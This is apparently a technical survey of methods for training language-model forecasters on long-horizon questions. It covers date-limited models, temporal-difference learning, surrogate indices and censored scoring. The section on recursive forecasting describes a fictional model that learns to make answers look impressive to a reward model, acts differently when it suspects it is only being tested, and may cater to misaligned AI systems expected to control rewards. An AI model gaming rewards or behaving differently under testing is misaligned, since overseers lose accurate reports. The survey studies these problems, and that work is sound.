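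The published runs stay well within these limits. The questions in *Future-as-Label* lasted up to several weeks. Forecast-Dojo's test events had to open and close within the same three months. In Thinking Machines' example question, about a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, the forecast comes 33 hours before the market closes.

### Using a model that knows less

A lab could get more years of outcomes by using an older model. It could train a model with a 2021 cutoff, for example, on five separate years of outcomes. The evidence would be harder to clean, however, because older pages have had more time to change. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

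Researchers in finance have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, which has a version trained only on text available up to 1999. By the end of 2026, trainers using that version would have 27 separate years of outcomes, still fewer than the 64 years needed in the earlier example to tell a forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.6.

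The paper acknowledges that its date limits reduce performance and suggests comparing ChronoGPT-Instruct with ordinary models of about 2 or 3 billion parameters. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) narrowed the gap by training models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of dated text. These models came close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which had no date limit, in common sense and reading comprehension. The results are respectable, but the model in *Future-as-Label* had eight times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

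Every new cutoff date also requires a new model. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained each yearly model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, and *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) lists heavy curation and retraining for each cutoff as the main drawback of this approach.

Whether a date-limited model is worth the trouble depends on how much ordinary models benefit from knowing the future. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used financial news to predict the next day's stock returns and found that a date-limited model did about as well as leading models without a limit. They conclude that the bias from future knowledge was modest in that task. *DatedGPT* compared versions of the same model with earlier and later cutoffs and found a significant advantage from future knowledge for some models, but not for an earlier version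 of ChronoGPT, which performed weakly overall. The advantage could be much larger when a model is asked directly whether a technique became popular, because the answer may be in its training text.

A more basic problem for research forecasts is that training data ending in 1999 includes nothing about language-model training libraries, so the model would have to learn the whole subject from its prompt. And if training did improve it, the lab would have a better small model from 1999, but it wanted to improve its current one. Such a model would be most useful for testing whether a model learns anything from twelve-month rewards that it doesn't learn from short ones.

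### Would more questions be enough?

The case for training on more resolved questions is fairly strong. Software can write new ones from each month's news, so a lab can build a new set for each new model. When Chandak and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an older 8-billion-parameter model, on increasing amounts of their data, its accuracy and Brier score kept improving. Their training also improved calibration on science and general knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting, and *Future-as-Label* reports better results on human-written questions after training only on generated ones. If a model can learn to weigh evidence and express uncertainty from questions that resolve quickly, it may not need to practice on ones that take months.

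Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on long horizons, asking it about events up to 2028 and checking whether its probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a technique can't be more likely to become a default by 2027 than by 2028. Training improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%. More consistent models tend to forecast better, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and Levy notes that such measures can be gamed. Showing that forecasting skill carries over to long questions would need separate evidence.

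Writing more questions from the same period also doesn't add more history to learn from. The 52,000 questions used to train OpenForecaster all resolved within 16 months. Sixteen months may be enough to correct a model's general habits, but not to learn how often research techniques catch on if that rate varies from year to year. News is a poor source of questions about research anyway. Chandak and colleagues point out that the press reports some scientific breakthroughs late, so a model may be able to find the answer in evidence from before the supposed resolution date.

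Training on more resolved questions looks like the right approach for questions that resolve within a few months, if trainers freeze the evidence, filter the questions and split them by date. But it can't supply several independent years of outcomes for a model whose training cutoff was last year. To train such a model on twelve-month questions, a lab has to wait for them to resolve or find something to reward sooner.

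## Can the model's own later forecasts stand in for the outcome?

A month after method M is published, the model can answer the same question again, now knowing which libraries have added M and whether anyone has replicated its results. The trainers could then reward the first forecast for being close to the second, instead of waiting another eleven months for the question to resolve.

*Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) trains an earlier prediction towards a later one instead of waiting for the final outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first proof that such a method converges to correct predictions. Its opening example is a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, TD learning immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. The ordinary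 method waits until Saturday and then moves every forecast towards what happened.

### Training each forecast towards the next

Write *p*ₜ for the forecast in month *t* and α for the learning rate. The update is

$$p_t \leftarrow p_t + \alpha\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

For the last forecast before resolution, the outcome *y* replaces *p*ₜ₊₁. Here are three of twelve invented monthly forecasts of whether method M will catch on. In this example it doesn't, and the learning rate is 0.1.

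| Forecast made | Forecast | Next forecast | TD correction | Correction from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At publication | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.010, after 1 month | −0.020, after 12 months |
| After 1 month | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.006, after 1 month | −0.030, after 11 months |
| After 11 months | 0.05 | None (outcome: no) | −0.005, after 1 month | −0.005, after 1 month |

A language model doesn't store a separate number for each month, so the trainers would instead change the reward by replacing the outcome in the Brier score with next month's forecast, *p*′. A rollout that forecasts *p* would then receive a reward of −(*p* − *p*′)². If *p*′ is 0.30, the four invented rollouts from the start of this report (0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60) receive −0.04, −0.01, −0.0025 and −0.09, and GRPO reinforces 0.35 most. The trainers have to hold *p*′ fixed during this step. If training could also move the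 later forecast towards the earlier one, the model could make them agree by ignoring new evidence.

The monthly corrections are closely related to the final one, because the total error is the sum of the changes along the way:

$$y - p_0 = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (y - p_{11})$$

Sutton uses this to define a family of methods called TD(λ). Each change in the forecast corrects all the earlier forecasts, and the correction is multiplied by λ for each month further back. With λ = 1 and the model updated only once, at the end, the result is the same as training on the outcome. With λ = 0, each change corrects only the forecast just before it, as in the table. With λ = 0.5, the fall from 0.30 to 0.24 lowers the one-month forecast by 0.006 and the forecast at publication by 0.003.

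### Why both targets have the same best answer

In the first row of the table, TD learning raises the forecast and the outcome lowers it. They agree on average if next month's forecast is good enough. Let *q* be the probability that M succeeds given everything known today, and let *P* be next month's forecast, which is uncertain today. Suppose that *P* will be the correct probability given everything known by then. Averaging over what might happen during the month,

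$$E[P \mid \text{today}] = E\big[\,E[y \mid \text{next month}]\;\big|\;\text{today}\,\big] = E[y \mid \text{today}] = q$$

For example, suppose next month's forecast is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If both are correct, M succeeds 40% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 50% overall. So the correct forecast today is 0.5, the average of the two.

The expected squared distance between today's forecast *p* and next month's is therefore

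$$E[(p-P)^2] = (p-q)^2 + \text{Var}(P)$$

This is the earlier result for the Brier score, with Var(*P*) replacing *q*(1 − *q*). A model trained towards next month's forecast therefore has the same best answer, *p* = *q*, as one trained towards the outcome.

The proof requires more than ordinary calibration, because the later forecast has to be correct given all the information behind the earlier one. If half of all questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly calibrated. But if M's chance is 0.8 given today's evidence, training today's forecast towards next month's 0.5 makes it worse.

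### A less noisy target

In the example where next month's forecast will be 0.4 or 0.6, that forecast is always 0.1 from its average, so its variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference of 0.24 comes from luck after next month, and a one-month target leaves it out.

By the earlier formula, telling 0.5 from 0.6 therefore takes 400 questions with outcomes and 16 with next month's forecasts.

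Sutton explains the advantage with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches this bad position from one they have never seen before, but wins anyway. A player trained on the outcome would rate the new position as winning, while one trained with TD learning would rate it as bad, which is more accurate because the win came from luck later in the game.

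He also describes how this can go wrong. If the bad position always leads to victory when it follows the new position, TD learning misses the connection. A forecaster could make the same mistake about M. Suppose the model finds in today's rollout that M's authors maintain two of the five libraries, but doesn't check this in next month's rollout. Training today's forecast towards next month's would teach the model to ignore useful evidence.

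Sutton tested the idea on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of seven positions and moves left or right with equal chance until it reaches an end. The learner estimates the chance of finishing on the right from each of the five inner positions. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through the same ten walks until its estimates stopped changing, the error was lowest with λ = 0, called TD(0), and highest when it trained on outcomes. Outcome training fits the results of those ten walks as closely as possible, including chance variation. TD(0) bases its estimates on how often the marker moved each way from each position. When the learner saw each walk only once, λ of about 0.3 was best and outcome training was still the worst.

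His proof that TD(0) converges to the right probabilities assumes a linear learner and a process in which only the current position affects what comes next. Language models and software libraries don't meet these conditions. TD learning can still work well when they aren't met. By 1993, Gerald Tesauro at IBM had used it to train a neural network that played backgammon almost as well as the best humans. But his program played 1.5 million games against itself, each with a definite winner, whereas a model forecasting twelve-month questions gets no outcomes in its first year.

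### A forecaster that agrees with itself

Suppose a model answers 0.5 to every question about new techniques, every month, when only 20% of them catch on. Each forecast matches the next, so the TD error is zero and the model learns nothing for eleven months. Then the first questions resolve, and the outcomes correct only the last forecast before resolution. Each earlier forecast can improve only after the one that follows it has changed.

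The next table shows how long this takes if each round of training moves a forecast a tenth of the way to its target. It ignores random variation and treats the twelve monthly forecasts as separate numbers.

| Forecast made | Rounds to remove half the error, TD(0) | Rounds to remove half the error, outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month before resolution | 7 | 7 |
| 3 months before | 27 | 7 |
| 6 months before | 57 | 7 |
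| 12 months before | 117 | 7 |

A real model would probably do better than this, because correcting its forecasts at eleven months would also change how it answers similar questions at ten months. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for small neural networks in an artificial setting, an earlier stage can start learning before the later one is accurate. But the number of updates the guarantee requires still grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

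The problem is worse when training happens only once a month. Suppose that each month the trainers ask a new batch of twelve-month questions, collect one forecast on every open question, and then train once. Even if each round moved every forecast all the way to its training target, TD learning would correct the last forecast after 12 months, the one before it after 13, and the first after 23. Training on outcomes would correct all of them after 12. TD learning is therefore slower than waiting for the outcomes when the model makes the same error at every date.

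Trainers can avoid this extra delay if they have saved the evidence available each month. When a question resolves, the current model can redo the eleven-month forecast, then the ten-month one, and work back to the start in a single session. Sutton suggests this backward order for stored data. Redoing the forecasts also avoids stale rollouts. Trainers could also use questions that are still open by having the current model forecast from last June's evidence and then from last July's. But until some questions resolve, nothing would correct an error that both forecasts share.

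Errors in later forecasts also limit the benefit of their lower noise. Suppose next month's forecasts are 5 points too high on average. The model would learn to make today's forecasts 5 points too high as well, however many questions the trainers used. In the example with variances of 0.01 and 0.25, the biased forecasts are a better guide to the true probability for up to 96 questions, and the outcomes are better after that. So later forecasts are most useful when outcomes are scarce.

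Trainers can also combine the model's later forecasts with the actual outcome. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a language model to decide when to ask a clarifying question in a conversation. The part of the system that estimates how well the conversation will go learns from the average of its next estimate and the final result. With method M, trainers would have to wait a year for the final result.

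### Do language models update correctly?

If a forecaster updates correctly, nobody can predict from its current forecast which way the next one will move. This is the *martingale property*. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six language models for it, using forecasting questions, opinions posted online and submitted research papers. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning, and the researchers measured how well the current belief predicted the next change.

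In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned as the models reasoned step by step. The effect was smallest in forecasting, where the score averaged 0.037 per step, so a belief of 0.8 rose by about 0.02 more at each step than a belief of 0.2. Higher scores went with worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the effects was statistically significant.

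These belief changes happened within one piece of reasoning, without new evidence, so they may not match how forecasts change over months. Even a good score wouldn't be enough to show that forecasts are accurate, since a forecaster that never changes its forecast gets zero, the best possible score.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested how small models based on DeepSeek R1 revised their forecasts after reading either the latest news item or every item since the first forecast. Reading every item gave no consistent improvement. Some models agreed less often with human forecasters about the direction of the change, and they overreacted to minor items when the human forecasts had stayed steady. Next month's forecast may therefore be noisier than the proof assumes, even though it draws on more evidence. Larger recent models may update better, but trainers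 should check this on resolved questions before using later forecasts as targets.

### Recursive forecasting

TD learning is a way to make a forecaster more accurate. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026), a post published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a similar chain of forecasts to get a model to apply forecasting ability it already has.

In the post's fictional example, set in August 2032, a model called Requiem is excellent at forecasting up to a month ahead. Users ask it about the presidential election in November, and it gives a polished argument that turns out to be wrong, even on points that its record suggests it should have gotten right. During training, Requiem could earn rewards based on outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. A reward model immediately graded its answers to questions that took longer to resolve, so Requiem learned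 to make those answers look impressive.

Arun calls a model that aims only to score well soon after it answers a *myopic fitness-seeker*. The proposal is to break the long forecast into steps, so that such a model always has a reason to be accurate:

| Date | What the model predicts | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September prediction of its October forecast | The prediction it makes on 7 September |
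| 7 September | Its October forecast | The forecast it makes on 7 October |
| 7 October | The election winner | The result on 7 November |

The argument works backwards from October, when the model does best by giving its honest view of the election. In September, its best guess about the October forecast is its current view of the election, and the same applies in August. If the model could foresee a mistake in its later forecast, the later version would have a reason to avoid that mistake, assuming it was equally able to spot it. The developers would explain this to the model, so the method might work before any training.

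This works only if the model expects its developers to score it as promised. If it suspects that it is being tested and will receive no reward, it may go back to writing answers that look good. Arun therefore advises developers to build a record of keeping such promises.

A comment on *higher order forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests the same kind of chain for human forecasters, who have little incentive to work hard on a question about 2050. They would predict next year's forecast, which would in turn predict the following year's forecast.

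### Where the chain can fail

The last forecast has to be scored against a real outcome. Otherwise, a model that always answers 0.5 would get a perfect reward because, as Arun points out, its predictions would only have to agree with its later ones.

The outcome also has to measure the right thing. In one of Arun's examples, developers ask which method of checking AI models for hidden misbehavior will work best, and they test the methods on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A forecaster would be rewarded for naming the method that does best on those models, even if that method fails on real ones. A forecaster may also predict whatever misaligned AI systems would reward, if it expects such systems to control the rewards by the time a question resolves. Arun recommends using the chain mostly for questions that will resolve well before this could happen.

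A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. In another example, several AI companies ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides slowing down alone is too risky, and speeds up too. The forecast is accurate and the model receives its reward, although a different forecast might have led to a safer result. Any forecasting system can have this problem, but Arun warns that it may be much harder to handle if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

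The proposal is plausible, but the post contains no experiment. A lab could test it on three-month questions by comparing the accuracy of the same model's direct and chained forecasts. If the chained forecasts were more accurate, the result would be hard to interpret unless the lab knew that the model had been holding back on the direct questions.

### How a shared bias builds up

Suppose every version of the model slightly prefers high forecasts and expects later versions to do the same. Arun represents this as a small bonus *bp* added to the expected reward for a forecast of *p*. If *m* is the forecast that the model expects to make next month, its best choice is

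$$\text{Brier: } p = m + \frac{b}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{log: } p = m + b\,p(1-p)$$

Under the Brier score, each step adds the same amount of bias, so the bias grows linearly with the length of the chain. Under the log score, when *p* is small, each step multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − *b*), so the bias grows exponentially. The next table shows both for *b* = 0.04.

| True probability | Brier, 1 step | Brier, 12 steps | Log, 1 step | Log, 12 steps |
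|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.207 | 0.289 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

For a bias of a given size relative to the reward, the log score is safer than the Brier score at any chain length, despite the exponential growth. Each step adds at most *b*/4 under the log score, because *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 0.25, while each step under the Brier score adds *b*/2.

Arun notes that some errors are added only once. A model that doesn't know much about elections makes a poor October forecast, but predicting that forecast from August doesn't add the same error again. Training should also reduce a bias that builds up, because it leaves a visible gap between one forecast and the next. With the Brier score in this example, the gap is 0.02 a month. If forecasts typically move by 0.1 in a month, about 100 questions are enough for the gap to equal two standard errors.

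An error that enters only once is harder to find. If the last forecast is 0.02 too high and all the earlier ones correctly predict that forecast, comparing forecasts with each other won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires actual outcomes, and for events with a 20% chance, it would take about 1,600 of them for a 0.02 error to equal two standard errors.

### Milkyway's written guidance

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also has a model forecast an open question repeatedly. Its system, Milkyway, compares the attempts to find out what the earlier ones missed, which the paper calls a *pre-resolution signal*. Milkyway uses this signal to edit a short set of written instructions that the model reads before its next attempt. The model's weights never change, so it isn't trained to match its later forecasts.

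After each forecast, Milkyway records the prediction, the reasons for and against it, the sources used and any remaining doubts. Once it has at least two of these notes, a language model acting as editor compares them for differences. The editor can add up to two instructions at a time and revise or retire old ones. The instructions cover what to monitor, where to find evidence and when to stay uncertain. They can't contain predicted answers or facts about the current situation. For method M, an instruction might be to check the libraries' release notes before blog posts about adoption.

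Wei and colleagues tested Milkyway with GPT-5.4 on two live benchmarks. FutureX is a weekly set of questions at four levels of difficulty, and FutureWorld is the daily system described earlier. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| System | FutureX | FutureWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search | 44.07 | 52.37 |
| Best system that learns from earlier questions | 53.80 | 60.84 |
| MiroFlow, the best other system | 57.55 | 66.27 |
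| Milkyway | 60.85 | 69.05 |

These results don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the systems differ in many other ways. The FutureWorld score covers 216 questions that resolved over five days. According to an appendix, the questions from three of those days had only one usable forecast each and don't test the written instructions.

### Is it more than trying again?

A separate experiment compared three versions of the same system on FutureWorld questions. Each version made forecasts on each of the four days before resolution. One version kept nothing between forecasts, one kept free-form notes, and one used Milkyway's instructions. The table gives the scores for forecasts made four days and one day before resolution.

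| Model and resolution date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 49.6 → 50.4 | 46.4 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 53.0 → 60.8 | 56.0 → 63.8 | 50.0 → 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 56.5 → 60.2 | Not run | 55.5 → 68.5 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 60.5 → 65.0 | Not run | 55.0 → 70.5 |

Wei and colleagues emphasize that the version with instructions improved by 9.1 to 13.1 points more than the version without memory. But it started lower in every row, even though its instructions were still empty then and the two versions should have performed equally. The gap on the last day, 5.5 to 8.3 points, is a fairer measure.

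Even that gap could be partly chance. Wei and colleagues also ran the system four times on the same day, with no new evidence between runs, and the version without memory scored 54.4, 40.1, 32.5 and 52.9 on 28 questions. They write that their main differences comfortably exceed this variation, but a lead of 6 or 8 points is weak evidence when identical runs can differ by more than 20. Milkyway did lead with all three models, which counts in its favor, although three of the four rows use questions that resolved on the same day.

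One case shows how the instructions could help. The question was what share of travellers within China would go to Hebei province on a certain day, and the answer was 4.48%. Milkyway first predicted 35.20%, after reading the wrong statistic. Its next three forecasts were 5.46%, 5.23% and 5.24%, while the version without memory ended at 27.18%. The instructions were to be cautious until the model found the exact measure, and later to go straight to the official page for it.

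However, the big improvement came on the second forecast, before the model had the instruction about the official page. According to the paper's general description, the model shouldn't have had any instructions by then, because the editor needs two forecasts to compare. The later instruction may have helped the model keep using the right page, but the model had already found that page without it.

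Milkyway's scores measure whether the system picked the right options on multiple-choice questions and how close it came on numerical ones, but they don't measure calibration. In the memory experiment, the longest gap between the first forecast and resolution was four days. Nobody has shown that comparing forecasts a month apart would produce equally useful lessons, though a year-long question would give the editor many more chances to find them.

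*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a model with signals from before resolution, rewarding the quality of the beliefs the model writes down during its research. It deliberately leaves the outcome out of training, so the model can learn from questions that are still open, but any mistake in how the trainers judge its beliefs will go uncorrected.

Milkyway checks its instructions against the outcome once a question resolves. Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether this check helps, or whether instructions from one question improve forecasts on another. If instructions don't help on other questions, a year of repeated forecasts on method M would leave the model no better prepared for the next technique.

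## What can be scored before a question resolves?

During the year before the question about method M resolves, trainers can base rewards on measurements available within weeks or months. These include downloads of M, other groups' attempts to replicate its results, whether a third library switches each month, and any probabilities that traders or other forecasters put on the outcome. The model then learns to predict the early measurement, which helps only if that also makes it better at predicting the answer.

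### Surrogates and the surrogate index

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. In trials of AIDS treatments, for example, doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood long before they know how long the patient will live. For method M, the surrogates might be downloads, replications and adoption by a single library.

Trainers can combine several surrogates into a *surrogate index*, the average outcome among past cases with the same early measurements. With *S* for the surrogates, *X* for what was known at the start and *Y* for the outcome,

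$$\tilde{Y} = E_{\text{past cases}}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

Here is an invented record of earlier techniques, three months after publication.

| Situation after three months | Share of techniques | Became a default within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Already the default in one library | 5% | 80% |
| Replicated, but not a default anywhere | 15% | 40% |
| Many downloads only | 20% | 20% |
| None of these | 60% | 5% |

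If another group has replicated M by then but no library has made it the default, M's index is 0.40. A rollout that forecast *p* would receive a reward of −(*p* − 0.40)², nine months before the deadline.

This reward is also less noisy than the outcome. Among techniques that looked alike at publication, the index has a variance of 0.037, compared with 0.141 for the outcome. Detecting a forecast that is off by 0.1 therefore takes about 59 questions with the index and 226 with outcomes, according to the earlier formula.

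The index is a valid substitute only under strong conditions. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, set them out for a company deciding which customers should get a discount. *Surrogacy*, a condition that Prentice proposed in 1989, means that once the surrogates are known, the action provides no further information about the outcome:

$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

where *A* is the action and ⊥ means "is independent of". The simplest way to satisfy this is for the whole effect of the discount to pass through things the company measures early, such as how much customers read. *Comparability* means that the link between surrogates and outcome is the same now as in the past data.

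A similar condition applies to what a forecaster knows, even though it doesn't act on M. The index gives the right target on average only if nothing the forecaster knew at the start would improve the prediction once the surrogates have been observed. Suppose the forecaster notices on the first day that M's licence forbids commercial use. Academics download and replicate M anyway, so its index is 0.40, but no library with commercial users will make it the default. If the trainers' index ignores licences, the reward will teach the forecaster to ignore them too.

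Comparability assumes, as the earlier theory of delayed bandits does, that the relationship between the early signal and the eventual reward stays fixed. New coding tools could change that relationship here too.

### How a proxy can rise while the outcome falls

An action can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when the surrogate has reliably predicted the outcome in the past. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives an example from streaming services. A change to the service could greatly increase viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling. Total viewing would rise, but more people would cancel.

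The same thing could happen to M. In this constructed example, the authors choose between a plain release and one with an eye-catching demonstration.

| | Downloads by hobbyists | Downloads by professional engineers | Total | Chance of becoming a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain release | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Release with demonstration | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 | 20% |

The demonstration puts off some of the engineers, and library maintainers listen to the engineers. Total downloads predicted success in the past because good techniques attracted both groups. The demonstration more than doubles downloads without improving M, so a reward based on total downloads would favor a higher forecast when the right forecast is lower.

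In this example, a hidden cause (the quality of the technique) affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) lists two other ways for the method to fail. A hidden cause may affect both the action and the outcome in the past data, as when large labs prefer fast techniques and also have staff to help libraries adopt them. Or the action may affect the outcome directly without changing the surrogate, as M's licence does. The paper's method can correct for hidden causes if researchers have other measurements that reflect them, but it can't correct for direct effects.

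Companies that run many randomized experiments have another remedy, because no hidden cause can explain why some users got a change that was assigned at random. Bibaut and colleagues compare many past experiments to estimate how much the outcome moves when a change moves the surrogate. Nobody randomly assigns licences or demonstrations to research techniques, so an index for M would have to rely on ordinary historical data.

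Surrogates can also influence which questions people ask. Bibaut and colleagues cite evidence from cancer research that scientists may favor treatments they can evaluate quickly. Trainers who rely on early signals could similarly drift towards questions about techniques that attract immediate attention.

### How well do surrogates work in practice?

Online companies have the best evidence on this because they run many *A/B tests*, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied tests of 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation software. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its 63-day average, then checked whether the predictions would have led Netflix to the same conclusions as the actual averages.

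The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version was significantly better, significantly worse or neither. That figure flatters the index because most versions made no significant difference. Always answering "neither" would have been right about 79% of the time. The results for successful versions are more informative:

- Of the versions that the index picked as significant improvements, 79% were significant improvements after 63 days (its precision).
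- Of the versions that were significant improvements after 63 days, the index picked 65% (its recall).

No version recommended on the basis of the index turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed improvements, while shorter tests could in principle let it run four times as many. For Netflix, the faster feedback therefore seems worth the loss in reliability.

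The trade is less certain for a year-long research question. The Netflix index predicted a 63-day average from the first 14 days of the same measure, so 22% of the period it was predicting had already been observed. A download count isn't part of the answer about M in the same way.

Yang and colleagues' study is a harder test. In August 2018, the *Boston Globe* randomly chose 806 digital subscribers from a sample of about 45,000, giving those at higher risk of leaving a greater chance of selection. It cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues then used the results to learn who should get a discount, and judged each set of choices by revenue over 18 months.

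Choosing which subscribers get a discount by maximizing revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy of giving nobody a discount. Choosing them with a surrogate index did beat that policy, except when the index used only one month of data. After one month the discount was still running, so nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

The index combined early revenue with what people read, but an index built from early revenue alone did not do detectably worse. Early revenue could therefore be a useful predictor despite being a poor target. This is probably because a discount reduces revenue immediately, while the subscribers it keeps pay later. A target of early revenue leaves out how much a subscriber who stays is worth, which past data can show.

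Choices based on six months of surrogates earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than choices based on the real 18-month revenue. The 95% interval ran from $24 less to $5 more, so a moderate loss is still possible.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a biased index can still lead to the best decisions if it gets the direction of each effect right. This helps an agent that only needs to choose the better of two research projects, but not a forecaster, which would learn the index's bias.

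Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same measure.

Early results do not always predict later ones. Facebook gave some users a version of its feed with fewer checks on content quality, and they were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. In both cases, low-quality content attracted people at first and put them off later. Research that gets attention before anyone has checked it could follow the same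 pattern.

The experts warned that a surrogate works well only among similar experiments, and that people can make it unreliable by trying to raise it directly. If activity after seven days has predicted activity after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on the seventh day, and the early figure will stop predicting the later one. M's authors could inflate its downloads in a similar way, though a forecaster couldn't. An agent that both chose research and earned rewards for downloads would also have a reason to inflate them.

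Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are very useful for checking a surrogate. For a forecaster, the equivalent is to keep some year-long questions until they resolve and compare the index with the answers. The experts also warn that there is little evidence on how effects change over time, partly because companies usually stop tests early when effects are large. Their confidence that reversals are rare therefore comes from an unrepresentative set of tests.

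### A question that is still open has partly been answered

The question about M is whether something will happen *by a certain date*, and each month reveals part of the answer. If fewer than three libraries have switched after six months, the trainers know that the event didn't happen in the first half of the year. Statisticians call a question *censored* if it is still open when they score it, because they know only part of its outcome.

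To use this information, the trainers need the model to forecast when the event might happen as well as whether it will. Mantic's forecaster, described earlier, already does something close to this by writing scenarios for the timing. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the model gives to the event happening in month *t*. The log score after *c* months is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \log f(t) & \text{if the event happened in month } t \\ \log\big(1 - f(1) - \dots - f(c)\big) & \text{if the question is still open} \end{cases}$$

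Suppose one rollout gives M a 5% chance of reaching three libraries in any month, if it hasn't already, and another gives it 10%. Over twelve months, the chances are 46% and 72%. If M still hasn't reached three libraries after six months, the first rollout scores 6 × log(0.95), or about −0.31, and the second scores 6 × log(0.90), or about −0.63, using natural logarithms.

| | 5% a month | 10% a month |
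|---|---|---|
| After six quiet months | −0.31 | −0.63 |
| If the event then happens in month seven | −3.30 | −2.93 |
| If all twelve months are quiet | −0.62 | −1.26 |

Suppose one forecast gives an event a 5% chance each month and another gives it 10%. After six months without the event, the 5% forecast has the better score, because six quiet months are more likely at 5% a month than at 10%. If the event happens in month seven, the 10% forecast moves ahead, but the earlier score was still right for the evidence at the time.

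This score is proper because, after six months, the question has seven possible results (the event happened in one of the six months, or it hasn't happened yet), and the formula is the ordinary log score for those seven. It stays proper only if the trainers fix the scoring date in advance. If they stopped following techniques that looked hopeless, the dropped questions would differ from the rest, and the scores would be biased.

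If the trainers update the model at six months and again later, the second update should use only the change in the score since the first. An event in month seven adds −3.00 to the first rollout's score and −2.30 to the second's. Using the full scores of −3.30 and −2.93 would double-count the six months without an event.

If the true chance of an event is 5% a month, about 80 independent questions scored at six months are enough to put the correct forecast two standard errors ahead of a forecast of 10% a month. With final yes/no answers, about 56 are enough. Scoring at six months therefore takes around 40% more questions, but trainers get the result six months sooner.

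GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a problem here too. If the true chance of an event is 10% a month and the rollouts in a group forecast either 5% or 10%, the 5% forecast scores better whenever six months pass without the event. That happens 53% of the time, so standard GRPO would on average push the model towards 5%.

Scoring after six months also leaves forecasts for the second half of the year untested. If libraries change their defaults mainly in a big release in month eleven, a model could predict the first six months perfectly without learning anything about that release. A forecast that assigns the same chance to every month hides this problem because it assumes that the later months resemble the earlier ones.

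### Why trainers shouldn't drop the open questions

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, training only on those resolved so far, though simpler, produces a training set in which every answer is yes. We can use the monthly chances to calculate the size of this error and correct it.

Suppose again that each technique has a 5% chance a month. Of 1,000 twelve-month questions, about 265 will have resolved after six months, all of them yes, though only 46% will end that way. Trainers could estimate the monthly chance by dividing the number of events by the number of months in which an event could have happened:

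| Treatment of open questions | Events | Months observed | Estimated chance per month | Implied chance over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 265 | 888 | 30% | 99% |
| Count their quiet months | 265 | 5,298 | 5% | 46% |

Treating the open questions as "no" errs in the other direction, giving a yes rate of 26%. Only the second row gives the right answer, and the censored log score uses the same information.

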